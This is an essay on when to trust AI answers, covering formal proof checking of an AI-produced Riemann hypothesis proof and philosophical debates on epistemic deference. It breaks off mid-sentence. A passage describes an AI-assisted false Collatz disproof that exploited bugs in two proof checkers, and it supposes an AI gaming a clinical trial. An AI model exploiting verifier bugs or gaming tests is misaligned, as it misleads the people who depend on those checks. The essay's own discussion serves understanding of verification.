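People can accept this proof without trusting Claude. The kernel would have rejected an invalid step even if Claude had been unreliable or sycophantic toward Alpöge. Claude is like Tymoczko's Martian mathematician Simon, except that Claude wrote out every step and mathematicians had a machine that could check them. Mathematicians still defer, because nobody has followed all the steps, but they defer to the checkers, which are much simpler than Claude and do the same narrow job for every proof.

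People also have to trust the definitions. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the checkers would have certified a theorem about some other function. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a press report in which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, speaking before the checks were complete, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof but warned that one has to be careful that Lean is proving what one wants. Volunteers read the relevant definitions and found that they state the classical hypothesis, with the trivial zeros set aside. This check was feasible because an expert can understand the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, even though nobody can understand 17 million lines in a day.

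Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular. It answers that a language model is statistical, whereas a checker follows exact rules, and that a bug in one version of the checker's kernel is unlikely to be in another version written in a different programming language. The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

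That is very reassuring about accidents and a little less so about deliberate deception. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof was false and passed because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report. Lean's release notice (2026) adds that a second checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

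Two checkers with different bugs will almost never both pass the same accidental mistake. But an AI that keeps rewriting a proof until every checker accepts it may eventually find a combination of bugs that lets a false proof through, even if nobody intended it to. Nobody could rule this out by reading 17 million lines. The best protection in the Riemann case came from two further checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it covers the checkers' logic but not the computers they run on. Hardware is a smaller worry, since a random fault in one machine would not recur in the same place on dozens of others.

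Most people who believe the result have not run any of these programs. They rely on ordinary testimony from Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean volunteers, although anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, waits longer before accepting one, and according to Techno-Science it requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

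The reliability of the source stops mattering only when the check is very good. Every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose one in a thousand of these claims is right, and a false proof has a one in a million chance of passing every checker. Then the odds are about a thousand to one that a claim that passes is right. If the checkers passed one false proof in a thousand, the odds would be only about even, and who made the claim would again matter a great deal.

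### Machine-made works with weaker checks

Some results can be checked without special software. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. Some results that AI systems found in 2026 were quick to confirm in much the same way. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one from July that resolved a problem open since 1939. The model found it on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

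A long argument in ordinary prose is much harder to check, even for someone who knows the subject. Buzzard is building a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needed one piece of background theory written out. He had two AI models write an account of it from some classic papers. He read the account and gave it to a team developing a tool that translates mathematics into Lean. On the first day of their workshop, the team told him that one of the claims was false and showed him a counterexample. In remarks that skybrian quotes, Buzzard says that the models had misdescribed a standard construction and that he had missed the error when he read the text.

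Tao told Live Science that forcing AI systems to write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. Developers have started to do this. When Claude found an unexpected result about the zeta function in August 2026, it recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. Hales needed more than eleven years to get his proof through a checker, so the lack of a formal version used to be no reason to doubt a proof. As AI systems make formal versions easier to produce, readers have a reason to wait before accepting a major proof that a developer announces without one.

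A program can be tested, as a drug is, or checked by proof. Running it on a thousand inputs can show that it works on those, while a proof in a tool like Lean can show that it works on every input. But whoever writes the proof has to say exactly what "works" means. Suppose she asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, and proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is in order, so she also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Mathematicians have the same problem with definitions, but it is worse for most software, because nobody has spent years vetting a one-line statement of what a hospital's booking system should do.

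### A cure that nobody can explain

Tao has argued that generating and verifying proofs isn't enough if nobody understands them, as the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports. In the autumn of 2026 he compared this with medicine, suggesting that if an AI found a cure for cancer, patients would want to know that a human cancer expert understood it before they took it.

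That account of Tao's comparison comes from a reply by the oncologist Vinay Prasad, who thinks the comparison gets cancer medicine wrong. Doctors already give drugs that nobody fully understands. They still debate how docetaxel works against prostate cancer, and nobody knows how the anaesthetic sevoflurane puts people to sleep, though Prasad wouldn't want an operation without it. Doctors ask for a successful phase 3 trial, a large study that usually assigns patients at random to the new treatment or the standard one and compares the results. If an AI's drug passed such a trial, Prasad argues, every patient would want it and every doctor would give it. Many patients already accept drugs on far weaker evidence.

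Prasad is right about the patient's decision. If a well-run trial shows that people like her live longer on the drug, she has a good reason to take it whether or not anyone can explain why it works. A trial tests a drug without relying on whoever proposed it, just as a proof checker does with a proof.

A clinical trial is a much weaker check than a proof. A proof covers every case its theorem mentions, while a trial gives an average for the patients who took part, over the months or years it lasted. A trial can also succeed by chance. By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 drugs, 10 of which work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If all 1,000 went to trial, 9 working drugs and about 25 useless ones would succeed, so only about a quarter of the successes would be real. A second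 trial of the successful drugs would leave about 8 that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't. In practice, laboratory work and smaller trials remove many useless drugs before phase 3, so a single success there usually deserves more trust than this example suggests. But an AI can propose candidates faster than any laboratory can screen them, and a rate of false successes that is tolerable when testing a few candidates becomes a serious problem when testing thousands.

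Some readers took Tao to mean instead that an AI might cheat to get a useless drug through a trial. Prasad, in *Can AI 'hack' a cancer clinical trial*, agrees that this could happen, but replies that people already produce misleading trials without AI and that most patients would accept the risk. His reply doesn't show that the danger would stay the same size if a system were optimising for a successful trial, and the Collatz episode is a reason to think it might grow.

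Prasad's examples also give understanding a larger role than his conclusion does. He writes that if a drug has a compelling mechanism and phase 3 data for one kind of tumour, patients with another kind will want it even without phase 3 data for theirs. The mechanism there replaces the missing trial. So a patient whose case matches the trial can do without an explanation, but a patient with a rarer tumour, or one who takes five other medicines, may need somebody who knows how the drug works.

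### When the check comes late or never

Events will eventually show whether a forecast was right, but often too late for the person who has to act on it. If an AI predicts that a new type of concrete will last a century, the engineer must decide now whether to build with it. She can speed up the test by exposing samples to heat, salt and frost in a laboratory, but then she has to trust that a year of this affects the concrete much as a century outdoors would.

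Early tests can even favour the wrong scientific theory. Introducing a conversation with Tao in *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. Copernicus put the planets in circular orbits around the sun, but his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, so someone scoring the two at the time would have chosen Ptolemy's. Kepler had a beautiful theory that the five regular solids fitted into the five gaps between the six known planets. It matched the data rather well but was wrong. If an AI had proposed Copernicus's and Kepler's theories in the sixteenth century, no check available then would have correctly shown which to accept and which to reject.

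Some historical claims are easier to check than others. If an AI dates an unsigned letter to the 1640s, a laboratory can examine the paper and ink, and an archive may hold another letter in the same hand. If it explains why a minister resigned in 1643, the only evidence may be three letters that historians have already read, and there may never be another way to test the explanation. A historian can still check that the letters exist and that the AI quoted them correctly. That would catch an invented source, but it wouldn't show that the explanation is right.

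With moral claims, people can check the argument but have no agreed test for the conclusion. Suppose an AI concludes that it is wrong to farm octopuses, because octopuses suffer on farms and it is wrong to cause serious suffering for the sake of a meal. Someone could write this argument in Lean and confirm that the conclusion follows, and biologists could look for evidence that octopuses suffer. But the premise that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a meal would be an axiom in the Lean version, and nobody could learn from checking the logic whether to accept it. Bostrom proposed deferring to a superintelligence about values in particular, where this kind of check helps least.

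### What checked works show about unchecked answers

When nobody can check a model's answer, its published proofs are a misleading guide to whether the answer is right, because a checker has already removed the failures. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, 20 of them correct, and its developer publishes only the 20 that pass the check. Every published proof is correct, but an unchecked proof from the same model has only a 2 per cent chance of being correct.

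Claude has certainly had failures as well as successes. Its August 2026 result was a by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not do at the time. A fair record of its proofs would have to include the unpublished attempts.

The verified proof is still strong evidence of ability. Luck doesn't produce 819,000 valid theorems and lemmas, even with a checker to catch mistakes. The proof is good reason to stop doubting that Claude can do serious number theory, and to take its unchecked suggestions in that field more seriously. But a user needs more than ability. Buzzard's two models could presumably have described a standard construction correctly, but they did not do so in the text they gave him.

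It is less certain how far the evidence reaches beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, success in mathematics should carry over to programming and engineering, but it gives much less reason to trust an AI's account of why a minister resigned. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability needed for such a proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

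In one unchecked answer, Claude gave a 0.05 per cent probability that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would appear within a 40-day period, and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Zvi judges this confidence entirely unearned, and thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. Human experts did little better. Thirty-five days before a proof was announced, Tao, one of the best mathematicians alive, suggested that one might come in 2050.

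## Replacing your own reasons or weighing them with the answer

A user who can't check an answer may still have an opinion about it. The man with the mole has read that a ragged edge is a bad sign, and he thinks his mole has one. An app with an excellent record then classifies the mole in the photograph as harmless. On the preemption view, the app's answer should replace his own reasons, so the ragged edge should no longer affect what he believes about the mole. On the total evidence view, he should weigh the answer together with the ragged edge, even if the answer counts for far more.

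### From commands to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority gives people preemptive reasons, which replace their other reasons instead of adding to them. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to decide where a fence should go. If each then weighs the ruling against their own view, they will go on arguing, and asking the arbitrator will have been pointless.

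Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose I judge, after doing my honest best to get at the truth, that I am more likely to be right if I believe what another person believes than if I work the matter out myself. On Zagzebski's account, that person's belief then replaces all my other reasons for and against the claim. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the replacement with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority knows she is late but doesn't weigh this against the red light when deciding whether to stop. In the same way, the man can remember the ragged edge as long as he doesn't use it in deciding what to believe.

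Katherine Dormandy and other critics have pointed out that the transfer isn't exact. For Raz, a command replaces only the reasons against obeying it. The law forbids murder, but people may still refrain because murder is wrong, and it is better if they refrain for that reason. For Zagzebski, an authority's verdict also replaces the reasons that support it.

### The track-record argument

An arbitrator's ruling can be useful even if it is mistaken, because it ends the dispute. A mistaken diagnosis of a mole doesn't have that use, so preemption (replacing your own reasons with the answer) needs a different defence when the question is what to believe. The usual defence is that it makes people right more often.

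Raz argues that if an authority is right more often than I am on some range of questions, I do best by following it every time. Suppose I instead make up my own mind first and, where we disagree, give the authority's answer extra weight, but not so much that it always wins. I then make mistakes only as often as the authority does in the cases where I adopt its answer, but where I keep my own, I make as many as before, which is more than I would have made by following the authority.

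Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats try to predict whether a light will flash red or green. When it flashes green 75 per cent of the time, the rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green about 75 per cent of the time, matching the frequency they have seen, so they are right only about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

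Lackey replies that nobody has to replace their own reasons to copy the rats. A person could keep all her reasons but give the authority's verdict so much weight that she always follows it, and she would get the same score. She could also do better than the rats with a different policy, such as following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. For example, she shouldn't believe a calculator that shows 2 + 2 = 5.

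Preemptionists usually answer the first of these points by considering credences instead of verdicts. In an example from Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, an authority has a credence of 0.78 in some claim, and I have my own reasons against it. If I give those reasons any weight, my credence will end up below 0.78, however heavily I weight the authority. If 0.78 was the more reliable figure, I have made my credence less reliable.

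Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, objects to the proposal that a layperson follow an authority except when it is wrong, because she is seldom in a position to know when it is. She may feel certain, but people are often certain of falsehoods about subjects they don't understand. Bokros, whose work Lange cites, makes a related point about expected accuracy, which measures how close a person's credences are likely to come to the truth. Anyone who could reliably pick out an authority's mistakes would be the better judge of those questions, so it wouldn't be an authority for her on them. On other questions, she can match the authority's expected accuracy by adopting its credence, and Bokros argues that she can't expect to improve on it by mixing in a judgment she considers worse.

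Bokros's last step sounds obvious, but a worse judge can sometimes improve on a better one.

### What a worse judge can add

Suppose a birdwatcher has 1,000 recordings, half of marsh tits and half of willow tits, two species that look almost identical. By ear she identifies 70 per cent of each species correctly, and an app identifies 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to misidentify a recording the app gets right as one it gets wrong.

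She and the app will agree on about 660 recordings, and both will be right on 630 of these. They will disagree on the other 340, of which the app will get 270 right and she will get 70. The app's answer is therefore about 95 per cent likely to be right when she agrees with it, and 79 per cent likely when she doesn't.

If she always adopts the app's answer, she will get 900 recordings right. Using her own judgment can't improve on that, because when she and the app disagree, the app is nearly four times as likely to be right as she is. If she settled the disagreements by tossing a coin, she would get only about 800 right.

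Her ear can improve her confidence, though. If she ignores it, she should give every answer from the app a credence of 0.9. Under the squared penalty used to score forecasts, her expected error is then

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.090.

If she instead gives the answer a credence of 0.95 when she agrees and 0.79 when she disagrees, her expected error falls to about 0.084. The gain is small, but using her own judgment also helps her decide where to look for mistakes. Of the app's 100 errors, 70 are among the 340 recordings on which she disagreed with it.

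So the preemptionists are right about which answer she should give but wrong about how confident she should be in it. Popowicz's example assumes that the authority's figure is more accurate than any figure that also uses one's own reasons. Here, though, the app's 0.9 is less accurate than the two figures she gets by listening for herself.

This depends on her errors being independent of the app's. If she had learned the two calls from the same mislabelled recordings that the developers used to train the app, she would share many of its mistakes. In the table, she is still right 70 per cent of the time and the app 90 per cent, and only the number of recordings that both get wrong changes.

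| Both wrong, of 1,000 | App right when they agree | App right when they disagree | Her expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent) | 95% | 79% | 0.084 |
| 50 | 93% | 83% | 0.088 |
| 75 | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100 | 87.5% | 100% | 0.088 |

If she shares three-quarters of the app's errors, her opinion adds no evidence about whether the app is right, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. If she shares all of them, she disagrees with the app only when she is wrong. The app is then certain to be right when she disagrees and less reliable than usual when she agrees.

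A fact that only she knows can shift the odds more than her own judgement of the call. Suppose the app identifies one recording as a marsh tit, but she remembers watching that bird dig a nest hole in a rotten stump. Willow tits dig their own holes, whereas marsh tits usually move into existing ones. The app's answer puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a marsh tit. If a willow tit is 30 times as likely as a marsh tit to be seen digging like this, the odds become 9 to 30, and the probability that the bird is a marsh tit falls to 23 per cent. She should overrule the app, even though it recognises calls better than she does, because its answer was based only on the recording.

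In general, she should reject the app's answer only if what she knows is more than nine times as likely when that answer is false as when it is true. Her ear changes the odds by a factor of only 7/3, so it never changes her answer. A fact three times as likely if the bird is a willow tit as if the app is right wouldn't change her answer either, though it would lower her credence in the app's answer from 0.9 to 0.75.

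### Whether a verdict cancels the layperson's reasons

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have given the most careful defence of preemption. It relies on undercutting defeaters, which remove the support that some evidence gives to a belief without showing that the belief is false. In an example from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, Fred sees widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but how they look no longer gives Fred any reason to think so, however many more he looks at.

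Constantin and Grundmann think that an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's reasons, because she learns from it that a better judge has already assessed her evidence. In Hexsel's reconstruction of the argument, if she gives any weight to one of her own reasons, her credence will differ from the expert's. But she has good grounds for thinking that the expert is better at both collecting and evaluating the evidence. So she would be adopting a credence that she has reason to consider less accurate, which is irrational.

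Grundmann limits the argument to cases that meet three conditions:

- The layperson has no reason to think that she holds evidence the expert lacks.
- She has no reason to think that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field.
- She has no reason to think that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer.

The nest hole does not meet the first condition, so Constantin and Grundmann would let the birdwatcher take it into account. Her judgment by ear is a harder case for them. She and the app worked from the same recording, so she has no evidence that the app lacks, and by their argument she should give that judgment no weight. But in the example with independent errors, using it makes her more accurate.

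The argument wrongly treats a better evaluation of the evidence as conclusive. The app evaluates recordings better than she does but still gets one in ten wrong. If two friends add up the same restaurant bill and reach the same total, each can be more confident in it even though they have the same evidence, because they would seldom make the same mistake. Her opinion loses all its value only if she is as likely to agree with the app when it is wrong as when it is right.

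That condition may hold for many laypeople. Most patients would do little better than chance at telling a melanoma from a harmless growth, and when two answers are equally likely, an opinion that is right half the time provides no evidence for either. Preemption is then close to correct because the patient's opinion was weak evidence to begin with, not because the expert's verdict cancelled it.

Jäger raises a different difficulty. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann allow her to count this against the prediction, because anyone with eyes can judge what is visible as well as an astronomer can, so the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. But the same would be true if she had seen the comet, so the astronomer would lose authority on the question as soon as someone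 confirmed the prediction.

It can also be hard to tell whether an expert has considered your reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński calculated that he should begin a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough and gave him a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor climbed into his own plane and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, without knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

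The user of an AI system is sometimes better placed than Bocheński to tell which reasons the answer already reflects. If an app receives only a photograph, its answer can't reflect the fact that the mole bled last week. The answer probably does reflect the ragged edge, because the edge is visible in the photograph and such edges were common in the app's training pictures. General knowledge about moles is therefore less likely to add information that the answer doesn't already reflect than a fact about what happened to this man last week.

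He may also be able to add the missing fact and ask again. Bokros discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's proposal that a person with extra evidence should believe what the authority would believe if it had that evidence too. If the authority is a human expert who is unavailable, a layperson has to guess how she would react, and may guess badly. A chatbot will answer the new question in seconds, but its record on photographs is little evidence of how well it handles symptoms that people type in.

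### Losing one's own grounds

Preemption looks strangest when the authority agrees with you. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and argues that its problems become especially serious in some such cases. In an extension of one of Dormandy's examples, a hiker recognises a purple flower as a Bavarian gentian from a book she read before her trip, and the botanist leading the hike then says the same. Under preemption, she should stop basing her belief on the book and base it on the botanist's word alone, which seems to leave the belief with less support than she could give it.

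Dormandy argues that it would often be better to keep both reasons. Together they can make the belief more probable than the botanist's word does alone. They also make it more stable, because the book still supports the hiker's belief if the botanist turns out to have invented her qualifications.

The standard reply is that the hiker would be counting the same evidence twice, because the botanist presumably relied on the same features of the flower that the book describes. Jäger answers that the hiker also learns that an expert drew the same conclusion from those features. This gives her a reason to think she read the book correctly. As with the birdwatcher, whether it should also make her more confident than the botanist depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

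On Dormandy's own proposal, a layperson's reasons add support when they favour the authority's verdict but carry no weight when they oppose it. The birdwatcher can't follow this advice consistently. The app is right about 90 per cent of recordings overall, so if it is right about 95 per cent of those where she agrees with it, it must be right about less than 90 per cent of those where she disagrees.

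A preemptionist can reply to the point about stability by saying that the hiker still has the book and can go back to it if she loses faith in the botanist. Lackey doubts that this would help someone who had relied on an authority for years. Such a person has had no reason to look for other evidence or listen to opposing views, so she may have nothing to fall back on if she rejects the authority. A doctor who has let an app read every scan for five years would face the same problem if the developer withdrew it. That is a good reason to keep some evidence of one's own, but it doesn't show that the doctor's confidence about any particular scan was too high or too low.

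### Absurd answers and predatory experts

The best-known objection to preemption is a case in which a doctor suddenly prescribes an absurd number of pills, in one version 4,000 an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient will be more confident that he shouldn't take that many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to his health. He can therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority, and preemption no longer applies.

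Lackey objects that the patient is still weighing, since he compares the advice with what he already knows and decides which to trust. It is also unclear how the advice could strike him as absurd if he had set aside everything he knew about pills. And some people won't recognize absurd claims as absurd. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely conclude that she is most likely to reach the truth by believing the group's leaders, and preemption seems to make it rational for her to accept whatever they teach. Jäger replies that the leaders are not authorities under definitions like his, which require an authority to really be in a better position, but such a definition doesn't help her find out that they aren't authorities.

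Bokros defends deference by rewording the requirement that a patient defer to anyone he regards as an authority. In the new version, he must either defer to the doctor or stop regarding her as an authority, and he should give up whichever belief he is less sure of. If he is 99 per cent sure that the doctor is the better judge and 99.9999 per cent sure that 4,000 pills an hour is a bad idea, he should doubt the doctor. This is sensible, but Bokros concedes that even a person who defers is then relying indirectly on all his evidence. Because people are almost never certain who is the better judge, Bokros ends up closer to the total evidence view than to preemption.

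Grundmann is less accommodating and argues that an expert's claim can seem absurd to a layperson and still be true. If a rope fitted tightly around the equator and someone added 12 metres to it, it could be lifted evenly all the way round to a height of about 1.9 metres (12 divided by 2π), though most people guess almost nothing. Someone who rejected every expert claim that seemed obviously false would reject this one, along with much of modern physics.

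Grundmann thinks a layperson may reject an absurd claim only if she has a reason from outside the expert's field. It would be enough that most other experts disagree or that the claim contradicts itself. Zagzebski mentions a version of the pill case with 40,000 pills an hour, which a layperson can recognize as physically impossible without medical knowledge.

Grundmann is right that absurdity alone doesn't prove an answer wrong, but it can still be evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on the source. A seemingly impossible result in a mathematics textbook is nearly always true, whereas a seemingly impossible answer from a chatbot is often a mistake. A user can measure how often by recording the answers that struck her as absurd and whether they turned out to be right. If 30 of the last 40 were wrong, she should expect the next one to be wrong too, even if 95 per cent of the chatbot's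 answers overall are right. That record may change as systems improve, and a user who still dismissed every absurd answer would miss the ones she could learn most from.

Lackey later raised another objection to preemption, which Hexsel sets out. An American gynaecologist abused his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, he is making a claim within his field, so preemption seems to require her to set aside her own reasons for thinking that it is an assault.

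Hexsel replies that the patient can discount the doctor's assurance, because he would call the procedure standard practice whether it was normal or an assault. She needs no knowledge of gynaecology to see this, so preemption leaves the reasoning available to her. The reply works, because preemption concerns what an authority believes, and a liar's words don't reveal what he believes. But it also means that a person must judge whether a source is honest before she lets its answers replace her reasons. By the same reasoning, if an app recommends its developer's skin cream whatever the photograph shows, its recommendation is no evidence that the user needs the cream.

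### Lange's rule

Lange applies the dispute to machines. He uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that when a user recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should replace her own reasons. The track-record argument makes this view more tempting than preemptionism about human experts, because some systems are more accurate than any human expert and don't get tired. Lange adds that AI systems are free of social and economic pressure, but this is doubtful because their developers face both.

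Lange rejects the view, because he thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine:

- Human experts may overlook a layperson's reasons, and so may machines. But a machine's success can make it seem infallible, so users may wrongly assume that it has already considered what they know.
- People can get stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. AI systems can also choose what their users see, and Lange thinks they lack the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that an expert is out of her depth.
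- A doctor who gives up her own reasons for a bare output gets none in return, whereas she could often have worked out some of a human colleague's.

The first two arguments concern mistakes people are likely to make if they try to preempt. They are good arguments against teaching preemption to the public, but a careful user who knew what the system had taken into account could avoid the first mistake. The claim about hesitation also needs qualifying, because many systems can now state their confidence and print their reasoning. However, earlier examples showed that neither reliably indicates whether the answer is right.

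As an alternative, Lange proposes a "total evidence view", on which the user should defer to an AI authority unless one of the four defeaters described earlier applies: the wrong domain, known errors, a comparable source that disagrees, or evidence the system probably lacked.

Despite its name, this is closer to preemption with exceptions. Lange says the system's output should contribute to the user's reasons without replacing them, but when none of the exceptions applies, the rule is simply to defer, so her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. The exceptions are also much like the limits Constantin and Grundmann put on preemption, which they say doesn't apply outside the expert's field or to evidence the expert has missed.

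The birdwatcher and the app have the same recording, the app is working within its domain, and she is not a comparably reliable source, so none of the exceptions applies. Under the rule, her credence should be 0.9 whether or not she agrees with the app. Weighing her total evidence would instead give her a credence of 0.95 if she agreed and 0.79 if she disagreed.

The rule also leaves open what to believe when an exception applies. The user is to withhold or revisit deference, whether the new fact is minor or decisive. Suppose the app, with a reliability of 90 per cent, has called the man's mole harmless, and he then notices a symptom that is three times as common with dangerous moles as with harmless ones. He should lower his confidence that the mole is harmless to 75 per cent rather than discard the verdict. If the symptom were ten times as common, he should lower it to 47 per cent. Lange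 does say that users may weigh such reasons against the output or ask the system again, and at that point the view is about weighing reasons.

Some philosophers object to compromises of this kind in general. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson and an authority can rationally keep disagreeing. Lange's rule can explain this disagreement when the layperson knows something that the authority doesn't, but not when the two have the same evidence and interpret it differently.

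Lange's rule is still a good rule of thumb for people who know little about the subject. Their own opinions would barely change the result if they weighed them properly, and they may well weigh them badly. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities under the rule, because accuracy is not enough. Somebody must also keep checking the system's reliability, and users must have some way to notice when an exception applies.

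Weighing the AI's answer with their own reasons is worthwhile for people who know the subject fairly well, but only if they form their own opinion first. If the birdwatcher looks at the app's answer before she listens, she may think she hears that bird even when the app is wrong, so her agreement would not be evidence that the app is right. Writing down her own answer first takes a few seconds and keeps her errors more independent of the app's.

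## How far to change your confidence, and when to pay for a check

The birdwatcher could work out how far to trust the app because she knew how often she was wrong, how often the app was wrong, and how often both were wrong at once. Most users know less than that. An app gives the man a figure, perhaps a 95 per cent chance that his mole is harmless, and he has to decide how confident that should make him. He then has to decide whether to act on that confidence or pay someone to check. Philosophers have proposed several formal rules for the first decision, and the second depends on how bad a mistake would be.

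### Experts and gurus

The simplest rule is to copy the source. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes this as treating the source as an expert:

P(H | the source has P′) = P′(H).

P stands for your credences, P′ for the source's, and the vertical bar for "given that". If you learn that a forecaster's credence in rain is 60 per cent, yours should be 60 per cent too. The rule can be limited to one subject, such as the weather.

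As written, the rule uses everything the source believes, but an app usually reports a single figure. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* shows that this makes almost no difference. Someone who would match the source's figure on any single claim will also follow the full rule, except with one kind of source. In the simplest example of such a source, three possibilities are arranged in a ring, and the source always splits its credence evenly between the true one and the next one around. The exception disappears if we split each possibility in two according to the result of an irrelevant coin toss.

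Copying goes wrong when you know something relevant that the source doesn't. Elga imagines secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, while the forecaster, unaware of this, gives rain a 5 per cent chance. You should then treat her as what Elga calls a guru:

P(H | the source has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is your extra information. If she would raise her figure to 40 per cent on learning about the seeding, 40 per cent should be your credence now.

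Elga thinks hardly anyone deserves to be treated either way, because both rules tell you to follow the source however strange its answers are. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, you should conclude that something was wrong with her. You should also have some doubt about your ability to choose good advisers. The rules are therefore best read as describing an ideal source, which a real one may resemble when its answers are within their ordinary range.

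### Better information or better judgment

Someone who treats a forecaster as an expert defers both to her information and to how she reasons from it. A forecaster may deserve only one of these kinds of deference. Elga imagines one who has all the meteorological data but is too drunk to interpret them. The philosopher Ned Hall draws the same distinction between "database experts", who have more information than you, and "analyst experts", who are better at judging what the information supports. The guru rule is for analyst experts, because it takes only the source's judgment and applies it to a fuller set of evidence than the source has.

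An AI system can be either, depending on the question. The mole app is mainly an analyst. It has no facts about this mole beyond the photograph, which the man can also see, but it classifies photographs far better than he does. (He hasn't seen the pictures it was trained on, but they affect the verdict only by shaping how it reads his photograph.) A chatbot that lists a drug's known side effects is mainly a database. It may give all the rates correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion for a patient who takes five other medicines.

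A user should ask a good analyst for a conclusion based on all the facts, but ask a good database with poor judgment only for the facts, which he or his doctor can then weigh. The guru rule can't help with an app that accepts only photographs, because the app can't give a figure that takes any other fact into account.

A tester can also examine a chatbot's judgment and its information separately. She can test its judgment by giving it every relevant fact about some settled cases and seeing whether it reaches the right conclusions. She can test its information by asking only for facts and looking them up. She could not tell from a single score for overall accuracy which of the two had failed.

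### Sources that doubt themselves

Good sources often admit that they may not be the best judge, and the expert rule has trouble with this. Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic systems, A and B, and a doctor wants to defer to the more accurate one but doesn't know which it is. System A gives an 80 per cent chance that it is the more accurate, which may be a sensible estimate.

Under the expert rule, if the doctor supposes that A is the more accurate system, she should adopt all of A's credences, including its 80 per cent credence that it is. But her supposition requires her credence in that to be 100 per cent, and she can't consistently have both. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call a source modest if it is less than certain that its own credences are the ones that deserve deference. The expert rule rules out deferring to a source that you think might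 be modest, even though a modest source may well be better than one that is always certain of itself.

The most popular repair is a rule called New Reflection:

P(H | the source has P′) = P′(H | the source has P′).

You adopt the credence the source would have if it learned that it was the one to defer to. In the hospital example, A would also be certain that it was the more accurate system, so the contradiction disappears.

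Dorst and colleagues accept that anyone who defers to a modest source must satisfy New Reflection, but they show that a person can satisfy it without deferring at all. Their example has two possibilities, which could be that the man's mole is harmless or that it is dangerous. He thinks these equally likely. The app gives a 20 per cent chance that the mole is harmless if it is harmless, and an 80 per cent chance if it is dangerous. The man knows this, so when he learns that the figure is 20 per cent, he can be certain that the mole is harmless. The app's credences would also move to certainty if it were given its own figure of 20 per cent, because in this simplified case it gives that figure only for harmless moles. The man and the app therefore agree as New Reflection requires.

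Yet the app always leans towards the wrong answer. If the man won £1 for each correct answer and lost £1 for each wrong one, he could expect to break even by guessing, but he would lose every time if he followed the app's credences. He can still learn a lot from the app by believing the opposite of what it suggests. That isn't deference, but New Reflection doesn't rule it out.

### Deferring opinions as deferring decisions

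Dorst and colleagues propose a different test, with the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". You defer to a source if, for every possible decision, you would rather base it on the source's credences than on your own current ones. The source supplies only the probabilities, and you still judge how good each outcome is by your own preferences. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

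They prove that the test is equivalent to a rule they call total trust:

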